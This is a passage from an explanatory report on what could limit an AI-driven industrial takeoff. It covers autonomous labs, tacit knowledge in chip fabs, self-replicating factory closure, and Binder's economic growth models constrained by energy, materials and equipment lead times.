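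In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in August 2025, designed plates of tiny reactions for Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston. Robots mixed the ingredients, left most plates to react for 20 hours and measured how much of a glowing test protein each reaction had made. GPT-5 then used the results to design the next round. After six rounds and about 36,000 recipes, the cost had fallen to $422 per gram of protein, compared with $698 for the best published recipe, and the yield was 27% higher.

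People still prepared the ingredients, loaded and unloaded the machines, and wrote all the protocols the robots followed. When the early results varied too much, they changed the stock solutions so the machines could dispense them more accurately. Halfway through, they improved the lysate and the DNA, and gave GPT-5 internet access and a copy of the best published recipe. Performance jumped in the next round, but nobody can say how much of the jump was due to GPT-5.

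Some of the saving may not be due to GPT-5. Lysate and DNA made up over 90% of the cost of the earlier recipe. The new recipe uses a sixth less lysate and about 40% less DNA, but the standard protocol used these lower amounts in every reaction, so GPT-5 doesn't seem to have chosen them. These two reductions account for at least 15 percentage points of the 23% fall in cost per litre. GPT-5's contribution was in the other ingredients, and it proposed several important ones before it had seen the published recipe that used them.

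The project took six months, but its six rounds of 20-hour reactions add up to only five days. With enough equipment to run each round's plates at the same time, and no delay between rounds, the same work could have gone about 36 times as fast before reaction time became the limit. The last three rounds took only two of the six months.

Container size was more of a problem. Smith and colleagues retested their best recipes in larger containers with the same amount of liquid, a fiftieth of a millilitre. The cheapest recipe made ten times as much protein in a small tube as in a tiny well on a plate, probably because more oxygen could get in. In the wells it had the lowest yield of the six best recipes, so a search using only the wells could easily have discarded it. When the team used another of the six to make twelve other proteins, only half were made in amounts large enough to see clearly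 in a standard test.

### Better choices in the later results of 2026

Some later work in materials used far fewer experiments. Takahara, Nishio and colleagues at the University of Tokyo had language models run an automated system that grows thin films (*Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents*, 2026). They tested it on lithium cobalt oxide, a common battery material. In 18 experiments, the AI grew good crystals and found that the best ones form only between 650 and 690 °C. It also wrote an explanation that people can check.

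Haozhe Wang's students at Duke University expected to spend several more months learning to grow a semiconductor only a few atoms thick. *一个材料科学家，敢把实验室交给AI* (孙, 2026) reports that they then let an AI choose the settings from published papers and the details of their equipment, and that the first attempt worked. Wang says people are still very important to the process, which he describes as a collaboration, not a closed loop. This is a single case, and nobody knows how close the students already were to succeeding. But they would have spent most of those months trying one setting after another, and better choices can remove that kind of delay.

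StatNano's *AI-Powered Lab Discovers Brighter Lead-Free Nanomaterials in 12 Hours* reports that a laboratory at North Carolina State University found brighter lead-free light-emitting materials in 12 hours, whereas a search led by people can take years to find a handful.

Despite these successes, *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026) concludes that automated synthesis has not considerably changed the overall rate at which people discover and make materials. Published recipes often leave out important details, and the machines need looking after. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, describes the students who keep round-the-clock laboratories running.

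### How far simulation can replace experiments

Prediction can remove the wait for an experiment by replacing it, and in one part of biology it has already replaced a great deal of laboratory work. Finding a protein's shape by experiment can take months or years, while Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts most shapes well in minutes. Its public database contains over 200 million predicted shapes. But AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 shapes that experimenters had worked out over five decades, and a chemist can't determine from a protein's shape alone whether a drug will be safe.

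Materials scientists have not had the same success. Public databases now list hundreds of thousands of compounds that calculations predict to be stable. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to make 34 of them by melting the ingredients together with an electric arc and, for some samples, reheating them for a week at 1,000 °C. Only four formed an ordered structure that nobody had reported before, and one of those structures differed from the prediction. Ten others came out with their elements mixed, a problem the A-Lab had also had.

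The usual calculation gives the energy of a perfectly ordered crystal at absolute zero. It doesn't cover how atoms mix at 1,000 °C, or whether a reaction will stall before reaching the most stable arrangement. The A-Lab's results showed no clear link between a compound's predicted stability and whether the robots could make it. The calculations also predicted that one compound of lanthanum, manganese and oxygen would be highly unstable, although chemists have often made it.

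Success depends a lot on how familiar the chemistry is. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe an earlier team that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds from a well-understood family. Another team, working with sulphur and selenium compounds, made none of 15. AlphaFold fits this pattern because it learned from thousands of earlier experiments. Simulation may therefore be least reliable for the unfamiliar materials that might be most useful in a fast takeoff.

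*Material Discovery Bench*, a benchmark from the company Discovered Materials, is more directly connected to chips. Stacking memory and processors would save energy, but the stack overheats unless the insulating layers carry heat away. Seven AI models searched for better insulators by computer. The best model found four promising materials per run. Across all seven models, only one candidate had a plausible recipe, and the company is still trying to confirm the discoveries in its laboratory.

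### Why Amodei expects tenfold and not a hundredfold

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, who used to work in biology, lists five things that would hold science back if intelligence were plentiful.

Experiments take time because cells, animals and machines respond at their own speed. Data can also be scarce. Physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few results from particle accelerators to choose between them. Some systems are so chaotic that even a superhuman AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than is possible today. People and their laws can slow work down, and nothing can get round the laws of physics, such as the speed of light.

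Even so, Amodei expects AI to fit the next 50 to 100 years of biology into 5 to 10 years. He thinks most progress comes from a few powerful tools, about one a year, and that more talented researchers could find them at least ten times as fast. His main example is CRISPR. Biologists had known about this part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He adds that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck.

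CRISPR is good evidence that a shortage of ideas can waste decades, but weaker evidence about what happens once ideas are plentiful, because the missed opportunity is easy to pick out in hindsight. Someone in 1990 would have seen thousands of odd facts about bacteria and would have had to test many of them.

Amodei doubts that AI could fit a century of progress into one year, because experiments take time and some have to follow others. But many discoveries don't depend on each other, so laboratories could work on them in parallel, and he is open to a thousand years of progress happening in 5 to 10 years. He also expects AI to find ways around some of these limits over time, for instance by using cells to learn what now requires animal experiments. A commenter in the forum discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* goes further and doubts that anyone can be confident there is no way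 to speed up or avoid most of these bottlenecks.

### Patients and production plants

Clinical trials are the hardest test of Amodei's forecast. He blames much of their length on drugs that barely work, because detecting a small benefit takes a huge study. Regulators approved the first COVID vaccines in nine months because the vaccines worked so well, and he thinks two months should have been enough. But in Pfizer's trial, volunteers received two doses three weeks apart, and the American regulator wanted a typical follow-up of at least two months after the second dose. Those waits alone add up to nearly three months. Recruiting more volunteers would have shown sooner that the vaccine prevented infections, but it couldn't have revealed a side effect that takes two months to appear.

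Amodei expects a very good drug to take about a year from start to finish. Three attempts in a row would then take three years, which fits his forecast. Anti-ageing drugs fit it less well, because it takes decades to see whether people live longer. He hopes for a measurement, perhaps a blood test, that would predict early whether a drug will extend life. Researchers could use blood samples from old studies to help find one, but they would still have to check that it worked for a new kind of drug.

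Slow clinical trials would delay cures but do little to slow an industrial takeoff, because chips and robots don't need to be tested on patients. Manufacturing has a similar problem when a process is scaled up. A tank of the same shape but ten times as wide holds a thousand times as much, with only a hundred times the surface area. Each litre then has a tenth as much surface to lose heat through, so a reaction that is safe in a flask can overheat in a factory. Engineers therefore usually build a medium-sized pilot plant before the full one.

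Suppose a new process needs a year in a pilot plant and another year to build the full plant, and engineers need results from each full plant to design the next process. They would complete five generations in a decade. If each generation made the same equipment twice as productive, productivity would rise 32-fold over that time. That would be extraordinary by today's standards, but productivity would still double only every two years, however quickly AI came up with ideas.

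A manufacturer could avoid some of the wait by running thousands of small reactors instead of one big one. Today that usually costs too much in equipment and staff, but robots could reduce both costs. This approach would suit medicines and specialty chemicals better than steel, because a small blast furnace loses too much of its heat.

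## Whether machines can acquire unwritten know-how

A new plant also needs people who can run it, and much of what they know isn't in the manuals. A technician may have learned that one machine needs slightly different settings from the identical machine beside it, or that a certain noise means trouble. Language models learned most of what they know from text, so this could be the hardest kind of knowledge for them to get. Such unwritten knowledge is one of Lee's reasons for expecting AI to need people for decades.

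### Knowing without being able to say

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, starts from "things that we know but cannot tell". Cyclists keep their balance without being able to explain how, and may even be completely wrong about how they do it. Polanyi counts recognition as a skill of the same kind. Medical students can memorise the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but they have to learn to recognise it at the bedside.

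Later researchers use the term more broadly. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi of the University of Edinburgh, quoted in Physics Today, include any knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be)" put into words. The difference between "has not" and "cannot" affects how a machine can acquire the knowledge. An AI can learn what nobody has written down by asking, watching, or searching the equipment's records. But if people can't put the knowledge into words, asking won't help, and the AI has to learn from examples or practice.

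Machines can often acquire unwritten know-how. Another of Polanyi's examples is recognising a face. British police at the time used a file of 550 facial features to help witnesses build a likeness, but the result was only a rough clue. Computers now recognise faces very well because engineers trained them on huge numbers of labelled photographs, without having to write down the rules. For many industrial skills, however, nobody has a comparable collection of examples.

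### A laser that nobody could build from the instructions

For *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied how a new kind of gas laser spread from the Canadian defence laboratory that invented it. He conducted interviews at seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and at the North American laboratories they had learned from. The laser was small and cheap. Someone who had already built the simple version could build another in a few days, and the more complicated version took several weeks.

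Even so, Collins found nobody who had succeeded using written sources alone. The laboratories that built a working laser had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had one, or had taken on someone who had worked there. Often a single visit wasn't enough. One group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to work, and gave up.

In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explains one of the hidden problems. The wire from the laser's upper electrode to a heavy capacitor, which stores electric charge, had to be short. People who had seen a working laser copied the awkward metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode. A circuit diagram shows which parts to connect but not how far apart they should be, so people who had only the diagram naturally put the capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long.

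Instructions could also be too strict. One laboratory described the shape of the electrodes in a set of equations and gave the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining, which a British laboratory found impossible. Another filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that sharing the fact that rough electrodes worked would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

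These examples fall on the easier side of the definition. Once somebody had noticed that the wire mattered, one sentence was enough to pass it on. Scientists also withheld some details because they were competing. A member of the laboratory behind the invention told Collins that an article never contains enough for anyone else to do the work.

Trial and error can replace a teacher, but it takes longer. The laser's inventors had no one to teach them, and Collins's study mentions two European laboratories that were at most six months behind them with the more complicated version. These cases are exceptions to a claim Collins and Evans make in a more recent summary, *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, that scientists can gain tacit knowledge "only through social interaction". If that claim had no exceptions, an AI would always need a human teacher.

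Unwritten know-how can take a long time to acquire. Western scientists needed about twenty years to repeat Russian measurements of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire, and Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes the delay partly to missing know-how. However, they did not necessarily work on it steadily for all that time, and an industry with a lot of money at stake would have tried harder.

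### What happens when the experts are gone

Nuclear weapons programmes had far more money than the laser laboratories. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, their skills would be lost when they died. A later programme would then have to reinvent much of the technology, even if it had the documents.

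Their main evidence is historical. The Soviet Union got a detailed description of the first American bomb from a spy and set out to copy it. According to *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article by the same two researchers, the copy took four years, slightly longer than the original project. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked with them.

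Four years is probably too high a figure for the time needed to relearn the skills. The Soviet Union was rebuilding after a war and had to create a whole industry to produce the material, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions. But the comparison suggests that a written description saves much less time than one might expect. MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed American designers, who insisted that their enormous computer programs had not removed the need for human judgement.

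### Copying a fab down to the paint

In a chip factory, even the engineers may not know which details matter. When Intel moved a manufacturing process from its development plant to other factories, engineers at each site used to make their own improvements. *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output* (Gasser, 1998), a paper from inside the company, found that these uncontrolled changes could limit output. With one generation of chips, a new factory took about a year to match the first factory's yield, the share of chips that work.

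Intel's solution was a rule called Copy Exactly. Its factories had to copy "everything which might affect the process, or how it is run", as WikiChip quotes it, unless copying was physically impossible or a change would bring an overwhelming benefit. In a talk published by STVP (2024), Stanford's entrepreneurship programme, an Intel leader says the rule covered even the air conditioning, the tiles and the paint. He says that when the managers asked to vote on the rule, he told them his vote would outweigh all of theirs.

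Copying like this transfers know-how that nobody has identified, let alone written down. It would suit an automated industry, which would have reason to build many identical fabs anyway. Every new engineer has to learn the job, but once a model has learned to run one fab, a company can install it in every copy of that fab on the same day.

The method works only if there is a successful fab to copy and the same equipment is available. It doesn't help develop the next manufacturing process, for which the know-how doesn't exist yet.

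### What TSMC moved to Arizona

TSMC's plant in Phoenix, Arizona, is the best recent test of how long it takes to move this knowledge between countries. The company started by sending hundreds of American recruits to Taiwan, from April 2021, to train for 12 to 18 months at a working plant, as AmCham Taiwan's *TSMC Prepares American Engineers for its First U.S. Fab* (2022) describes. It also sent teachers from Taiwan to Arizona, where about half of the 2,200 staff at the end of 2024 came from Taiwan, according to a New York Times report quoted by 9to5Mac.

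In July 2023 TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, postponed mass production at the company's Arizona plant from late 2024 to 2025. He blamed a shortage of skilled installers, an explanation that a construction union called offensive (Taipei Times, 2023). Fortune (2024) also mentions safety and management problems, so missing know-how was probably only part of the cause.

The delay was short. Volume production began in late 2024 and yields are comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix in *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that the fab was contributing to profits by July 2026.

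In October 2024 the head of TSMC Arizona said that early yields were about four percentage points higher than at comparable Taiwanese fabs. *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) gives two reasons to be careful with that figure. TSMC had already used the process in Taiwan for more than two years, so its engineers had solved most of the problems before moving it. Arizona also started with chips of about 100 square millimetres, while a fab in Tainan was making Nvidia processors of nearly 800.

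A larger chip is more likely to contain a defect, and one defect can ruin it. If 90% of the small chips work, a chip with eight times the area has only a 43% chance of working (0.9⁸), because all eight patches of that size must be free of defects. Two fabs with equally good staff can therefore have very different yields if their chips differ in size.

Even with these caveats, the Arizona plant is evidence that this know-how can leave Taiwan. TSMC moved it in about three and a half years and did much of the training during construction. An earlier TSMC plant in Washington State took four years to run normally and remained less profitable than the company's Taiwanese fabs, so TSMC seems to have got better at moving its know-how abroad.

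But Arizona had plenty of teachers, and some are still there. In May 2025 most of the Taiwanese staff were on temporary assignments to train new employees, according to Axios' *Inside TSMC's cultural shift in Arizona* (2025). A manager quoted in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Arizona struggles to overcome vast differences* says the site "cannot keep relying on Taiwan sending people here". In December 2025, Wccftech's *TSMC's Arizona Plant Is Sending Engineers In Batches To Taiwan* (2025) relayed a report that American engineers were still going to Taiwan to learn newer processes.

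If people have to do the teaching, the time it takes could limit how fast the industry grows. Suppose each new engineer needs one experienced engineer as a teacher for 18 months and can then teach someone else. The number of experienced engineers could then double at most every 18 months. After three years there would be four times as many, while an industry that doubled every year would need eight times as many. An AI that could do the work would remove this limit, because a company could copy it without retraining it.

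### If every chip worker vanished

In the conversation with Cotra, Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving behind the machines and the textbooks. Lee thinks it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know something specific about a particular machine.

Patel, Lee and Koch write that restoring advanced chipmaking from zero would take decades, though that presumably includes the time to rebuild the factories. Most of the historical cases took less time. The laser laboratories lost months, and the Soviet programme took four years.

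A fab could still be a harder case, because the skills it requires depend on one another. If a chip goes through a thousand steps and each step ruins one chip in a thousand, 37% of the chips survive. If less experienced staff ruin one in a hundred at each step, only about four in 100,000 survive, and it is hard to tell which steps caused the losses. The staff would have to become good at nearly every step before the fab could produce many working chips.

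Cotra has two replies. One is that companies will have trained AI on the work by then, since automating what the Taiwanese specialists do would be profitable. The other is that AI may become good enough at learning to manage without the specialists. It would study the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee doubts that automating the staff would be worth so much. He expects that fabs have already automated most routine work and that people remain mainly to fix machines, so replacing them would save salaries without making the fab much faster. Cotra answers that the profit would come from building more fabs, because AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make. This argument is convincing for TSMC but less so for the many small suppliers further up the chain, which, as the interviewer Clara Collier points out, have less reason to pay for this kind of training.

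Cotra's second reply depends on how quickly an AI can see the results of its mistakes. An advanced wafer spends three or four months in the fab. If the AI could judge a change only from finished chips, and each change depended on the result of the last, ten rounds would take around three years, however fast it thought. It could learn much faster by measuring wafers partway through and by testing many settings at once. A very capable AI with working equipment therefore seems likely to need more than a few months to acquire the know-how, but not decades.

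The thought experiment is a fair test of whether AI could survive without people, but it is stricter than necessary for judging whether a takeoff could happen, because in most scenarios the experts are still there and their employers pay them to help.

### Whether AI can talk a beginner through the work

Until robots are good enough, AI in both *AI 2027* and Shulman's account directs people who lack the skills themselves. Two studies from 2026 tested something similar in biology.

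*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest and longest randomised trial of its kind. Beginners did complex tasks in a real laboratory, one group with access to language models and the other without. Access did not raise the share who finished within the time allowed, but it helped people get started and get further through the work.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The researchers suggest that demonstrations may teach some skills better than text can, such as keeping samples free of contamination or judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Polanyi would probably have agreed about the cells, since judging their health takes the same kind of skill as recognising a disease at the bedside.

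AI helped much more when the work was on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners answered biology questions and wrote code, either with language models or with ordinary internet access. After statistical adjustment, AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. It made a clear difference on every test except one, which asked for long written answers.

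The two studies used different tasks, so the gap between their results doesn't measure the value of tacit knowledge exactly. The laboratory trial also used models from mid-2025, which are now well out of date, and its participants had to describe their problems to the AI. A newer model that watched through a camera might notice a mistake that a beginner wouldn't think to mention. Assembling a robot may also need less judgement than growing cells. Still, the trial is a reason not to assume that an AI that knows how to do a job can get an untrained person to do it.

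### Recording people at work

If people learn better from demonstrations than from text, robots may too. Several robotics companies now record people's movements with cameras and wearable devices. Generalist's box-folding robots and Figure's household robots learned partly from such data, and Figure's did far worse without it.

This is strong evidence that robots can learn skills nobody has put into words. Few people could explain exactly how they fold a towel, but nearly everyone can fold one, so companies can collect as many examples as they are willing to pay for. Examples may be scarce for rarer know-how, such as why one machine in Tainan keeps failing, which only one specialist may know.

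Recordings can also leave out the most important parts of a skill. Polanyi noted that motion studies identify some of the movements involved, but that a learner still has to find the knack of putting them together. A video of a technician tightening a bolt doesn't show how much resistance she felt or which noise made her stop. Wearable sensors could capture some of this, and a robot could work out the rest by practising if mistakes do little damage, as with towels. Mistakes with a lithography machine are very expensive, so a robot couldn't practise on one as freely.

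Rare problems are harder still. A box-folding robot gets hundreds of attempts an hour, but if a fault happens once a year in each of a company's twenty fabs, cameras will record only twenty repairs a year, some of them on slightly different machines. An AI would have to learn each repair from a handful of examples, or understand the machine well enough to work out a repair it had never seen.

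## Whether the whole supply chain can close on itself

Suppose robots have learned every job in a robot factory, and the factory makes all its own parts except one kind of bearing. Once the world's spare bearings run out, robot output can grow only as fast as the supply of bearings.

A self-reproducing production system's closure is the share of its parts, materials and energy that it can make for itself. Even at 99% closure, the supply of the remaining 1% can limit how fast the system grows.

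### A factory for the Moon

Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a factory that a NASA study group designed in the summer of 1980 to copy itself on the Moon. It would start from a 100-tonne "seed", very roughly the payload of four Apollo missions. In the first year, robots would pave the ground with slabs of melted lunar soil and unpack a round factory 120 metres across, under a roof of solar cells. Other robots would dig soil from a pit around the edge. A chemical plant would extract metals and other materials from the soil, a workshop would turn them into parts, and an assembly section would build the parts into more machines.

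After that, the seed would make its own weight in machinery every year. If each factory copied itself separately, there would be 512 of them ten years after landing. Growth would be faster if all the factories worked together on each new copy, with two finishing it in six months, three in four months, and so on. Freitas and Zachary calculate that annual output would then reach about a million tonnes after ten years and pass four billion tonnes after eighteen, roughly what all human industry produced at the time.

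These figures assume complete closure, which means the factory would have to supply its own materials and power and direct all its own work. It would also have to make every part in large enough quantities and fast enough.

Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had estimated achievable closure at 90 to 96%. Engineers called the rest "vitamin parts", which are light but hard to make, such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments. The first copy of the lunar factory would need 4 to 10 tonnes of them, which a rocket could deliver. After ten doublings, the factories would need 4,000 to 10,000 tonnes a year, so production of these parts on Earth would have to double as often as the factories did.

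The last few per cent are hard partly because making a missing part takes a new machine, which has parts of its own. Suppose a design starts with 1,000 kinds of part, and every two kinds need one new kind to make them. The list grows by 500, then 250, then 125, and settles at 2,000. If every ten kinds need nine new ones, it settles at 10,000, and if every kind needs a new one, it grows without limit. Freitas and Zachary note that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

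Rare elements cause a similar problem. For each element, the soil needed per kilogram of machinery is

soil = share of the element in the machinery / (share in the soil × fraction recovered)

If an element makes up a thousandth of the machinery but only a hundred-thousandth of the soil, and the plant recovers 93% of it, each kilogram of machinery takes about 108 kilograms of soil. The plant can extract every element from the same soil, so the total soil required is the amount for whichever element takes the most. The table shows the result for three lists of materials.

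| Materials the factory must supply | Number of elements | Soil per kilogram of machinery, for full closure |
|---|---|---|
| Those in the lunar factory's own design | 18 | 45 kg |
| An average of American non-fuel consumption | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| Those used across American industry | 84 | 2,984 kg |

In all three cases, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil would be enough for more than 90% closure. On the longest list, nearly all the digging is for the last 10%. Freitas and Zachary conclude that it may be cheaper to import 5 to 10% of the factory, or to design the machines around common elements, as the lunar design does.

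They call their design a proof of principle and its numbers crude. The soil calculation also covers only elements, and making a microchip takes much more than having silicon. But the design shows that designers can improve closure by making machines simpler as well as by adding more of them.

Earth's industrial economy as a whole already has full closure, because its machines, with people's help, make all its machines. A takeoff needs the same economy to grow much faster, and the parts of it that make machines are small.

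### From today's economy to a fast-growing one

Binder's estimate of a yearly doubling applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. To see how long it would take to get there, he starts with a simple model. Each year, investors put a fraction f of the ordinary economy's output Y into a fully automated sector. That sector has capital K and reinvests everything it makes, so it grows by itself at a rate g:

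dK/dt = gK + fY

If the automated sector starts from nothing and Y stays constant, then after t years

K = (fY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled when the automated sector also produces Y. If producing Y takes capital worth c years of output, this happens when K = cY, or after

t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gc/f)

For example, with g = 0.6 and c = 3, output doubles in about 4.5 years if investors put in 13% of output, about the share that the United States now spends on buildings and equipment. If they put in only 0.1%, it takes about 12.5 years. Investing 130 times less delays the doubling by only eight years because the automated sector soon grows mostly from its own output. A small start would therefore delay the explosion without limiting its eventual rate. However, closure is built into the model, since money can always buy whatever the automated sector lacks.

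Binder's fuller model divides the American economy into 71 industries, each of which can produce only as much as its installed equipment allows. A planner decides at every moment what to build next, without letting anyone's consumption fall below today's level. Over a long enough period, the best plan is nearly the same whatever goods the planner ultimately wants. The planner first builds up the mix of industries that grows fastest, then switches to making those goods near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because on a long journey it is usually best to take the motorway, even if it isn't the most direct route.

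In this model, machinery and metals double within months because they start from so little. Electricity is the slowest of the important industries because it is already large and power stations need a lot of equipment relative to their output. If plants keep their present hours, electricity output doubles after 4.3 years, quadruples after 6.2 and reaches eight times its starting level after 7.7. If they run round the clock, these increases take 2.4, 3.8 and 4.9 years. Making robots and computing free would bring the first doubling forward by only about two months.

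The table adds construction lags and lower investment, with plants running round the clock. It shows the years until electricity output first doubles.

| Share of output invested | No lag | Six-month lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as possible without reducing consumption | 2.4 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Half | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 30% | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |

A six-month lag delays the expansion by much more than six months, because each stage has to wait for the one before it. Builders can't finish the power stations until factories have made the turbines, and those factories need machine tools from other new factories. Binder expects an average lag of about four to six months in a robot economy and concludes that the first doubling would take four to five years and the second only a little over two more. He finds that the time to double rises roughly linearly with the lag. If that continued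 beyond the range he tested, a two-year lag on everything would push the first doubling to about nine years.

Binder also tests whether an economy could speed things up by scrapping buildings and machines it no longer needs. This saves a few months at most, even if nothing goes to waste, because people are still using most of what exists and a large part of the rest is housing. That seems to conflict with the forecast in *AI 2027* and from Shulman that converted car factories will produce the first wave of robots. Both the forecast and Binder's result could be right, since converting car factories could greatly speed up robot production and do almost nothing for electricity supply.

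The four-to-five-year figure is for a well-planned expansion. Investors wouldn't know in advance which machines would run short, and the first robot builders would still be learning. But the economy would probably have started shifting towards robots and machinery before full automation arrived, which would save time.

### Metals and fuel

New factories need raw materials, and miners use up the easiest deposits first. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, this depletion would hardly slow the growth of metal production. Iron, the main material of a growing economy, is no problem, because the richest ores contain only about twice as much iron as the poorest now mined.

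Copper is harder to supply. Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use, so doubling the world's buildings and equipment would take about as much again. The average ore was about 2% copper in 1900 and is about 0.5% today. If the economy doubled, the next deposits would be about 0.37% copper, and mining each tonne of copper would take 1.4 times as much equipment as it does now. If it grew tenfold, each tonne would take 3.3 times as much. Below about 0.1%, copper atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting them could take hundreds of times as much energy.

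Aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. It conducts less well, so an aluminium cable needs about 60% more cross-sectional area, but the cable still weighs half as much. Binder estimates that even without such substitutes, poorer ores would lower the maximum growth rate only from 0.79 to about 0.77 a year. The effect is small because mining is only about 1% of output, so it could become much more expensive without slowing growth much.

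Oil would run short much sooner. The world has used about 1.57 trillion barrels and could recover about 1.5 trillion more. Binder estimates that about 500 billion went into building today's factories, roads and other structures. Doubling that stock would take 700 billion to a trillion barrels, including the fuel burned for other purposes along the way. Building an economy five times the present size would take 2.5 to 3.5 trillion, more than the oil left to recover. Chemical plants can make liquid fuel from coal or gas, which would both last much longer, but burning them on that scale would do enormous damage to the climate.

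An economy that gave up fossil fuels would grow more slowly. The table shows Binder's maximum growth rates if plants run round the clock and all power comes from a single source.

| Source of power | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Today's mix | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Today's mix, with oil and gas needing five times the equipment | 0.58 | 14 months |
| Nuclear, at projected 2030 costs | 0.50 | 17 months |
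| Solar with four hours of batteries, at projected 2030 costs | 0.45 | 18 months |
| Solar with four hours of batteries, at 2023 costs | 0.37 | 22 months |

The solar figures are too optimistic, because four hours of batteries won't last through the night. Binder accepted this when a reader pointed it out. Factories could shut down after dark instead, but they would lose much of the benefit of running round the clock.

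### How quickly a power system can pay for itself

A power system also has to produce the energy used to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 megajoules a day, its energy payback time is ten days. An economy that ran on such panels and used all their energy to make more could grow by at most 10% a day, which would double it in about a week.

Today's systems are much slower. Binder calculates that the power industry in an electrified American economy running on solar panels would have an energy payback time of about 1.6 years, including the energy its suppliers use. That alone would prevent the economy from doubling in less than 13 months.

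He then describes a solar power system that engineers might build after decades of progress, in an economy where speed matters most. Present-day panels have glass and frames to help them last 25 years. In an economy that doubles every few months, a panel needs to last only a year, so Binder replaces it with a thin plastic film that robots unroll on the ground. The system includes batteries made mostly from iron ore and a 1,000-kilometre power line. In about ten days, it generates as much energy as was used to make it. When he includes the factories that make the system and the time they take to build, he finds that it could double in about 16 days.

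This is a limit for energy alone, and the design is speculative. One catalyst in the batteries has worked for only hundreds of hours in tests but would have to last a year. The film's light-absorbing layer uses iodine and caesium, and known reserves of these would run out after a few doublings of the world's power supply. Iodine also exists in seawater, and Binder thinks a design without caesium should be possible.

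Abundant energy wouldn't be enough for very fast growth. After Binder adjusts for an economy without human workers, for example by removing offices, today's technology could double output about every seven months. Free energy would shorten that only to about five and a half months, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. He thinks robots and chips might slow growth more than energy does, since their supply chains are longer, but finds them much harder to analyse.

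### The wait for turbines and transformers

Companies trying to build power stations now face a more immediate problem, a shortage of gas turbines and transformers. GE Vernova, one of the three main makers of large gas turbines, ended 2025 with orders and reservations for about 80 gigawatts. It plans to raise its output to about 20 gigawatts a year, and at that rate clearing the queue would take about four years. Power stations also need large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity so that it can travel long distances. American buyers were waiting about two and a half years for one in mid-2025, up from about one year in 2021.

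*The AI Industrial Explosion* leaves these waits out of its growth rates because they reflect the length of the queue rather than the time it takes to build a turbine, which is much shorter. That is reasonable for an economy already growing at full speed, since its turbine makers would have expanded with everything else, but less so for the first few years, because a long queue is a sign that one industry has too little capacity.

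The shortage would get much worse in a takeoff. The United States has roughly 1,200 gigawatts of generating capacity, so doubling it in four years would mean adding 300 gigawatts a year, or 15 times GE Vernova's planned output. Solar panels avoid the wait for turbines, and the world installed about 600 gigawatts of them in 2024, but they produce much less than their rated power on average, and solar farms still need transformers.

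Manufacturers have been slow to expand partly because they remember the early 2000s, when orders for gas turbines collapsed after a boom. A government could remove that worry by guaranteeing to buy the output. Training people and building factories would still take time, and some suppliers further up the chain would have to expand too. For example, only one American company makes the special steel for transformer cores.

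### What an industry average can hide

In Binder's tables, that special steel is part of a much larger steel industry. If an industry makes $99 million of ordinary steel and $1 million of transformer steel, it can nearly double its output without making any more transformer steel. The table would then show enough steel for every industry, even though transformer factories stood idle for lack of the kind they need.

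Dividing the economy more finely doesn't necessarily lower Binder's estimates, though. With 398 industries and free labour, the maximum growth rate is 0.61 a year, compared with 0.57 for the 71 industries used in the transition model. Binder attributes such differences to broad averages, which mix industries that need a lot of equipment with others that need little. A more detailed table allows the economy to concentrate on the industries that need little.

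That comparison is reassuring about averages, but it doesn't test for dependence on single suppliers. If only one firm knows how to make a part, the part may be unavailable even when there is money to buy it, and even a very detailed table could miss this. More detail would help most with the transition, because it would show which small industries have to grow a hundredfold before the rest can double.

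Binder's treatment of trade also hides shortages. It holds imports and exports at their present level and assumes that the United States makes everything extra itself. For products the country mostly imports, this means building up an industry that barely exists there, at the average cost of the larger industry it belongs to.

### Rare-earth magnets

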